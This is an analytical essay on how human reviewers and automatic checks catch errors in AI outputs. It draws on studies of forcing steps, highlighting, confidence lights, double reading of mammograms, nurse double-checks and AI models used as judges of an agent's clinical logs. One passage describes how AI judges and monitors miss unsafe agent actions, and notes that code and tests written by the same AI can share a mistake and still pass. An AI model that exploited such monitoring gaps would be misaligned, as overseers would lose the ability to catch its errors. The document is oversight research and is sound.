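A better model weakens the reviewer's incentive to check, because each check is less likely to prevent an error. Tracing more of the errors that escape review strengthens that incentive. Budgeting time for the check (the change in the last row) also helps, because a reviewer who loses almost nothing by checking needs only a small reason to do it.

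Real reviewers are less calculating than this, and many check because they take pride in their work. But those who do calculate whether a check is worthwhile will use their own estimate of e, which may be far too low. The people in Marcoccia's experiments were far too confident in answers that were nearly always wrong. A reviewer that confident would skip the check even under a heavy penalty.

Money can also discourage checking when the reviewer profits from the AI's answer. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that some decision-makers may prefer AI advice without an explanation when their own money is at stake. For example, a loan officer who earns commission on each approved loan has a reason not to look closely at a recommendation to approve.

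Heavy penalties also give people a reason to hide mistakes. In *Human error*, Reason argued that managing risk depends on a culture in which staff report errors and near misses, which they will do only if they trust the organisation to treat them fairly. Fear of the consequences may partly explain why Steven Schwartz took so long to acknowledge the invented cases in the Avianca filing.

An employer can reduce this conflict by holding reviewers accountable for doing the check rather than for every error that gets past it. A reviewer who records which source confirmed each figure can then report a mistake found later without admitting to carelessness. Reporting also has to be easy. The crowd workers flagged fewer errors when they had to type one extra number for each flag, so a long form for every AI mistake would probably lead managers to underestimate how often the system fails.

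## Do prompts, highlights and forced first judgements help reviewers catch more?

An employer can also change what reviewers see and do while they check an output. Software can require reviewers to enter their own judgement first, delay the AI's answer, mark doubtful passages, show how confident the AI is, or put the evidence beside the draft. These are partly system-level controls, because reviewers can't skip them. But the result also depends on the reviewer, who can still enter the first judgement that comes to mind.

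Some of these devices, such as a required first judgement, only make reviewers think harder. Others, such as highlighting a sentence that contradicts its source, also give them new information about the AI's answer. New information should raise d′, which measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. Thinking harder can also raise d′ if reviewers have knowledge they would otherwise not use. If they don't, it may only lower c, their threshold for rejecting an output, so that they reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones.

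### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a required step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI advisers existed, for example by having a doctor name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, some people answered before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who later tested their own forcing steps, over-reliance in the 2021 experiment was lower with these steps than with displays that only explained the AI's advice. However, people disliked the most effective versions and found them frustrating.

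Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer should protect them from anchoring, which means being swayed by an answer they have already seen. It also exposes any disagreement with the AI, which should prompt a second look. A delay gives people time to work out their own answer, though it did not help people find rare targets in visual searches.

Some evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien patients, people working with a timer also over-relied on the AI less if they answered first. But deferring less helps only if people still accept good advice.

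A test with doctors and medical students found no benefit from having them make a judgement before seeing the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before each recording. The other half listened and gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

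All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The results therefore concern how people respond to a failing system and don't measure how often any real model fails.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Because all the advice in that block was wrong, these figures are also the two groups' catch rates.

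The accuracy with which people who judged first recognised heart murmurs before seeing the AI's verdict did not change significantly from block to block. In the last block, they were right whenever they disagreed with the AI, so they could lose accuracy only by giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Judging first could add to this doubt, because it confronts people with every disagreement.

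The study provides stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so they cannot tell whether the bad advice or the mismatched pictures mainly caused the pattern.

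Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could detect malfunctions with tools that monitor, for instance, changes in how often the AI reports an abnormality. That check would have missed the failure in the last block, where the AI called the right number of recordings abnormal (half of them) but the wrong ones.

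Whether judging first helps may depend on how sure people are of their first answer. The participants rated their skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. A specialist with good reason to trust a first judgement might keep it. Recording first judgements could also keep reviewers in practice and let the employer see how well they do without the AI.

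### Questions about the AI's plan

Asking for a first judgement is easy when the answer is "normal" or "abnormal", but harder when the output is a long report. Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they will follow, which a reviewer can question before judging the draft. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in July and August 2025 with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

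After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked the feedback for mentions of the planted errors.

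Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked a button. The paper concludes that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but these comparisons show only that it did better than the what-if exercise.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). A coding mistake might explain this, because the adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups and also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, as it would if the researchers had counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. If so, the assumptions exercise roughly doubled the odds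 of accurate feedback (1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2). Until the researchers explain the reversal, the experiment can't show whether the exercise is worth adding.

Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide for choosing between such exercises. People who did both exercises gave them higher helpfulness ratings than people who did only one, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower than the control group's.

### Disclaimers, uncertain words and withheld answers

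*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three interventions in one experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus.

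A control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it. A third group saw it with highlights on the words that the model had been uncertain about. The fourth group received guidance towards the answer but not the answer itself, which should make people finish the reasoning themselves.

The devices reduced over-reliance, but most did not help people tell good advice from bad, because people also used good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved this ability, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people who doubted the advice on a logic question could recheck the argument, whereas in the other task they could not count beans hidden behind other beans. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the experiments by Vicente and Matute, where a warning reduced errors on images that people could easily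 classify for themselves.

On both tasks, withholding the answer made people better at keeping their own answer when it was better, but they needed significantly more time. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less than plain advice. Part of the problem is that these highlights show where the model could easily have continued differently, which isn't necessarily where it made a mistake. A language model generates text in small pieces and gives each possible next piece a probability, and the highlights mark pieces with a low probability. The model might split the probability between "big" and "large" but give an invented name a high probability.

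The experiment also gives a reason to distrust reviewers' confidence. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Everyone had to make a first judgement, so the results show what each device adds to that step. Each person answered only two questions of each type, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

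### Highlighting errors and omissions

Highlights can do more if they come from comparing the draft with something outside the model. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture. It involved 140 of Accenture's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). Chakraborty was Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, so the company was reporting on a tool it might develop.

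Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts and could use as much of them as they liked. Orange highlighting marked statements that might be untrue. Information from the prompt that the draft had left out appeared in blue below the text. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw none.

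| Measure | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The article does not give the catch rates, so it is unclear how many errors each group missed.

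The improvement in detecting omissions is the most useful result, because reviewers find omissions especially hard to catch. Still, people with the blue list detected only about half of them, even though the list apparently named them. Marking text as probably correct seems to have slowed reviewers without helping them. The group without purple highlighting did not take significantly longer than the control group, but with about 47 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate delay.

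Highlighting can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves unmarked. The researchers left some of the planted errors unhighlighted, which could have tested this, but the article gives no separate catch rate for them. That rate matters because NHS breast-screening readers using AI found little more than half as many of the cancers the AI had missed as they did without it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If h is the share of errors that the tool highlights, the overall catch rate is

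s = h × s₁ + (1 − h) × s₂

where s₁ is the catch rate for highlighted errors and s₂ is the catch rate for the rest. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 50 errors, and that reviewers catch 60% of them without highlighting and 90% of those that the tool highlights. The table shows what happens if they stay equally alert to the other errors, and what happens if their catch rate for those errors halves, roughly as it did for the breast-screening readers.

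| Errors highlighted | Catch rate for the other errors | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (no tool) | 60% | 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 8 |
| 80% | 30% | 11 |
| 40% | 60% | 14 |
| 40% | 30% | 23 |

A good tool helps even if reviewers pay less attention to unmarked text. But if their catch rate in that text halves, a tool that highlights fewer than half of the errors does more harm than good. In the Accenture experiment, both people and algorithms prepared the highlights, so a fully automatic tool might highlight a smaller share of the errors. The published results also don't include how often people removed true statements, which would show whether false alarms increased.

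After the experiment, people who had seen highlights were no more likely than the others to say they knew what errors to look for, which is a reason to doubt that highlighting trains people to find errors once the highlights are removed. The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so the AI still largely determined what people wrote.

### A traffic light for doubtful diagnoses

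Researchers in Lahore tested a confidence signal, which applies to a whole answer, unlike a highlight, which points to a passage. In their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

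Physicians in the intervention group saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that it was 100%. A control group saw the same recommendations without the notice or the light.

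Physicians with the notice and light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the physicians without knowing which group each was in. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses a physician listed, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

This is some of the stronger evidence for any device, because it comes from a randomised trial with doctors. But the 7.6 points are an average over three cases with right recommendations and three with wrong ones. If the two kinds of case carried equal weight, the gains on them add up to about 15 points. If the device made no difference when the recommendation was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the recommendation was wrong. If it also put physicians off right recommendations and lowered their scores there by 5 points, the gain on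 wrong ones was about 20. The average alone can't show whether physicians became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or separate the effect of the notice from that of the light.

The trial may overstate how well the light would work on a model's own mistakes. When researchers insert an error into a recommendation, a model that would have given the right diagnosis can easily detect the conflict. But when ChatGPT makes the error itself, whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis may also lead it to approve that diagnosis. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1 itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) excluded self-checking from its system, arguing that a model has the same biases when it checks an answer as when it produces one. The other two raters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies but could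 still share some of GPT-5.1's mistakes.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If the three models rate a planted error at 30%, 40% and 50%, the average is 40% and the light is red. If all three make the same mistake and rate a wrong recommendation at 92%, 95% and 98%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. A right recommendation with the same ratings would also get an orange light, so the physician couldn't tell the two apart. The trial tested only planted errors, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

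The 7.6 points and the 14.0 points in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the device removed about half of the harm from wrong advice. The earlier trial compared physicians who received only right recommendations with physicians who received some wrong ones. In the second trial, both groups received wrong ones, and only the notice and light differed. The second trial also used a newer model and had no error-free group to show how much harm there was to remove.

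### Explanations

An explanation should let the reviewer follow the AI's reasoning and notice where it goes wrong, but people can take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and accept the answer without following the reasoning.

Extra detail can persuade people in the same way. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications followed the AI's overall advice more often when the two agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them did not change people's decisions. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

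More capable models do not seem to give explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how much justifications from seven models helped raters judge whether answers were correct. Larger models and those with more training after the initial stage gave more accurate answers, but their justifications were no more useful to raters and were sometimes worse, particularly when the answer was wrong. Adding relevant information from outside the model helped, but rewriting the justifications in a different style or having the model express its confidence did not. Most of the raters were language models and the study with human raters was small, so the finding is less certain for people.

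The format of an explanation can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Step-by-step reasoning may help because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, which gives them more to check than a list of plausible conditions does.

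Even detailed reasoning can hide an error if a step is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six AI models on chains of reasoning with planted flaws, and omissions were the hardest for both to detect. A second AI checking the reasoning may therefore miss the same kind of error as the human reviewer.

### Evidence beside the answer

Showing reviewers the evidence should help more directly, because they no longer have to find something to check the answer against. The lawyers in the Avianca case, for example, would have been much less likely to miss the invented decisions if their software had tried to display the text of each one.

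Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) studied how 208 people use evidence when an AI helps them check facts. Each person saw eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and could open the two documents each verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. All participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

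Participants named the evidence as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the evidence. So the people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to use it, and adding an explanation can make them even less likely to do so.

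Because everyone in the experiment could open the documents, it can't show how much access to evidence raises the catch rate. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources. But participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so the links may have influenced them more than the sources' contents.

In a small trial run of the Warren experiment, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. In the first three sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people use an AI, so they added a time limit and instead asked participants whether to use its verdict. An employer who wants independent checks might instead ask reviewers what the evidence shows and give them time to read it. Three sessions are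 far too few to prove that this works, but it would cost little to test.

### Which devices improve discrimination?

The table sets out how far the evidence supports each device as a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

| Device | Main result | Better discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Less deference in some experiments, no gain with heart sounds | Not shown |
| Questions about the AI's plan | No clear gain over clicking "Proceed" | Unclear |
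| Disclaimer | Less over-reliance | On logic questions only |
| Highlighting words the model was unsure of | Little effect | No |
| Withholding the answer | Less over-reliance, more time | Mostly no |
| Highlighting likely errors and omissions | More errors and omissions found | Probably, but false alarms unknown |
| Accuracy notice and traffic light | Higher diagnostic scores | Probably, for planted errors |
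| Separate verdicts from parts of the AI | More acceptance when they agreed | No |
| Step-by-step explanation | More accurate diagnoses by radiologists | Possibly |
| Evidence beside the answer | People found it the most useful source | Plausible, but not tested directly |

The devices with the best results gave reviewers information about the specific output they were checking. In the Accenture experiment, algorithms and people had already looked for errors and omissions, and in the second Lahore trial, three models had already rated each diagnosis. Much of the benefit therefore came from these earlier checks, whose results the devices showed to reviewers. If those checks are poor, a better display can't make up for it, and reviewers may over-rely on the highlights or the light just as they over-rely on the AI.

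Devices that mainly make people accept less of the AI's output can still be worth using where a missed error would do far more harm than a false alarm. Accenture similarly adjusts its controls to the risk, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Anyone starting an AI project there has to answer four questions about it, and higher-risk projects automatically receive more oversight.

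An employer can test a device before adopting it by having some reviewers use it while others check the plain output. Both groups should get a mix of right and wrong outputs. The wrong outputs should include mistakes the AI made by itself and some that the device fails to mark. Otherwise the test will show how well reviewers follow the device, but not how many errors they miss when it is wrong.

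## Do second reviewers and automatic checks catch what the first reviewer misses?

The highlights and traffic lights in those experiments showed reviewers the results of an earlier check. An organisation can also have a colleague, an ordinary program or another AI model do a second check, as a separate step that every output has to pass before anyone uses it. The second check only matters where the first has failed, so it has to catch the kinds of error the first tends to miss.

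### How much a second check adds

Suppose that two reviewers check the same outputs, and an error escapes only if both miss it. If the first reviewer misses a share m₁ of the errors and the second a share m₂, then

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The symbol φ ("phi") measures error correlation. When φ is 0, one reviewer's misses don't help predict the other's, and the share missed by both is m₁ × m₂. When φ is 1, both miss exactly the same errors, so the second reviewer catches nothing new.

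The reviewer in the earlier worked example misses 20 of the 50 errors (40%). The table shows how many would still be missed with different second reviewers.

| Second reviewer's miss rate | φ | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | – | 20 |
| 40% | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 13 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 15 |
| 40% | 1 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 12 |

The reviewer in the last row is much worse at finding errors than the first reviewer, but is still slightly more useful than a reviewer who is as good as the first and whose misses correlate with the first's at 0.41.

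A second check also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 4% of the 950 sound outputs, independently of the other, and either can stop an output, adding the second reviewer raises the number of sound outputs stopped from 38 to about 74. A third person who settles disagreements can clear many of these, but may also approve an output with a real error.

When two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, an organisation can often find the cause. They may lack the same knowledge because they had the same training, or they may rely on the same incomplete database. Their mistakes also tend to overlap more if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, because people are reluctant to change an answer someone has already proposed, as the Greek teachers were with grades.

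### People and AI models err on different items

The values 0.41 and 0.60 come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with AI models. In the study, 416 online workers made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deceptive messages from an AI, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions.

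The human answer was right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet's on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5%, Sonnet was right and people were wrong. Always picking the better of the two answers would have given 78.0% accuracy. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than people overall.

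Some of these differences are large enough to consider when planning reviews. In one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

The correlations cover all the answers that people and models gave to these questions, not the errors that two reviewers miss in finished drafts. They are only plausible values in the table above, and the correlations for experts checking work in their own field could be quite different.

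People's errors became more like the AI's when they had its help. In one version of the experiment, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. People corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors without help and 20.6% with its suggestions. For Gemini's errors, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5% with help), because people also correctly answered more of the items that the AI had got right.

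By a rough calculation from these figures, the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's was about 0.4 when people had not seen its suggestions and 0.6 when they had. People who had seen the suggestions were therefore about as likely to share Sonnet's errors as a second AI model was.

The comparison is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the versions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. On two sets of tasks, the models had web search when answering alone but not when helping people, so people sometimes saw worse answers than the ones the researchers scored. Still, the pattern matches the experiments in which people followed wrong advice and made mistakes they would have avoided alone.

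An organisation that collects separate answers from a person and an AI still has to choose between them when they disagree. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose based on each side's confidence, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. Confidence was a poor guide partly because a model can repeat the same mistake. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule rejected 39 correct human refusals because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

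An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found even less to gain from combining people's answers with a model's. People were right where GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. When the two disagree, looking at the evidence again is probably more useful than using a formula to pick an answer.

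### Two readers for each mammogram

Many countries already use second reviewers in breast screening. Two radiologists independently read each mammogram, a practice called double reading, and a conference or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

Double reading still misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. More radiologists would have found only some of the rest, because extra reviewers can't catch a problem that isn't visible in the material they review. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found after screening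 had cleared them. When radiologists re-read the women's mammograms, they saw signs of cancer in 37 (31.1%) and nothing in the other 82.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also gave the radiologists support in detecting cancers.

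*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These are the closest thing in screening to errors that reviewers miss, although some grew or became visible only after the mammogram. The table also includes detection figures from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

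| Measure | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but does not establish that fewer cancers were missed.

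The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, since

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The figure overstates the benefit if some of the extra cancers would never have harmed the women who had them. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

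MASAI is unusually strong evidence because it followed real patients in a working programme and counted the cancers missed in each group. It shows that a programme can drop the second radiologist for most mammograms without missing many more cancers, if the AI selects which ones. It cannot separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the AI's help with detection. Sending the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists may also reduce the prevalence effect, because cancer is less rare in that set.

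The radiologists in MASAI had the AI's help as they read, so its errors could influence theirs. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this combination did better than conventional reading.

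A larger trial, which has just begun in England, will test whether software can replace the second human reader of mammograms, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, CNA reports in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Two nurses for each medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. The evidence for this practice is much weaker than for double reading. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is a 29% reduction, whereas an independent second reviewer in the worked example would cut escaped errors by 60%. The researchers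 who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

A systematic review found too little evidence to say that two checks lead to fewer errors than one, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies in the review had not defined an independent check or had not looked at whether nurses carried one out. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two nurses. The hospital recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier. With so few errors, this comparison could not have revealed even a large difference.

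A second nurse can sign for a check without having done it independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* contrasts independent checks with "primed" ones, in which the nurses confirm the details together. The review found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary hinder double-checking.

Even when a check takes place, it can fail. In simulated emergencies with children, *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found 29 errors that nurses could still have corrected at the double check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together but did not notice the mistake. In the others, the check apparently did not include that step. Nurses on an ordinary ward have more time, so they may well do better.

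Having a partner can also make each person check less, an effect psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation experiments in which teams of two noticed no more autopilot failures than one person. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people checked an automated system less when they had a partner. In one experiment, two partners together did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than one person working alone.

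The formula for two reviewers leaves out this risk because it treats their miss rates as fixed. If having a partner raised each reviewer's miss rate from 40% to about 63%, the pair would miss about as many errors as one reviewer working alone, even if their misses were uncorrelated.

Peter LoDuca's signature on the Avianca filing also did not provide a real second check. A more useful second reviewer would receive the draft and the sources without the first reviewer's verdict, and record which source confirmed each claim.

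### What a program can settle

Fatigue and trust in a colleague don't affect an ordinary program, but it can only make exact comparisons that someone has specified. For example, a citation checker that looks up each case in a database with good coverage would have flagged every invented decision in the Avianca filing. It would also flag any real case missing from the database, so a person still has to check the flagged cases.

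A program can also find invented quotations like those in *Fivehouse* by comparing each one with the text of the opinion. This comparison can't show whether an accurate quotation supports the argument, because that depends on what the court was deciding and how the law has changed since. In the teaching protocol *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) has students judge separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim, because a real paper may not say what the AI cites it for.

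Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, which shows that the program works for those inputs. If the same AI writes both the program and the tests, it can make the same mistake about the task in both, and the program will pass. A proof checker such as Lean goes further and confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

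| Output | What a program can settle | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | Whether the case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the argument |
| Figure in a report | Whether it matches the table it cites | Whether it is the right figure for the purpose |
| Computer program | Whether it passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
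| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Medicine order | Whether the dose is within a set limit | Whether this patient should have the medicine |

Automatic checks therefore make the most sense as a first stage that leaves reviewers more time for the questions in the last column. People may wrongly assume that a pass settles those questions too, like the developers who assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

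### AI models as judges

Another AI model can try to answer the questions that an ordinary program can't. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) examines how well this works using mutation testing, a method from software engineering in which engineers deliberately put a bug into a program to see whether their tests catch it.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct logs of an AI agent working in a simulated patient-record system. Most came from real agent runs, and the rest were scripted. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged whether each log was safe. The largest was gpt-oss 120B. Stronger models would probably catch more errors, so the catch rates apply only to these six.

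When the AI judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. When they saw everything the agent had done and the patient data it had retrieved, they flagged faulty records 75 percentage points more often than correct ones, and the false alarm rate fell to 6%. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing patient data that the agent had misreported. AI judges, like human reviewers, seem to need the evidence more than an explanation.

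In 9 of 40 wrong verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge's explanation pointed out that a reported value contradicted the patient's record, but the judge still rated the work safe. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model trained for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based program that checked, for instance, whether the agent had looked up the right patient and the required test. The table compares its catch rates with those of a majority vote among the six judges.

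| Planted error | Rule-based program | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Order that ignored a test result | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported patient data | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the judges caught 97% of the errors. The program missed 29% and the judges missed 13%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 4% (0.29 × 0.13), close to the actual 3%. In contrast, combining the six judges raised the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

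The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would achieve, because Ghafouri knew the tasks when writing the program's rules and planted only one error in each record. The study also cannot measure how many false alarms the program would raise, because the program had already passed all the correct records. False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real error.

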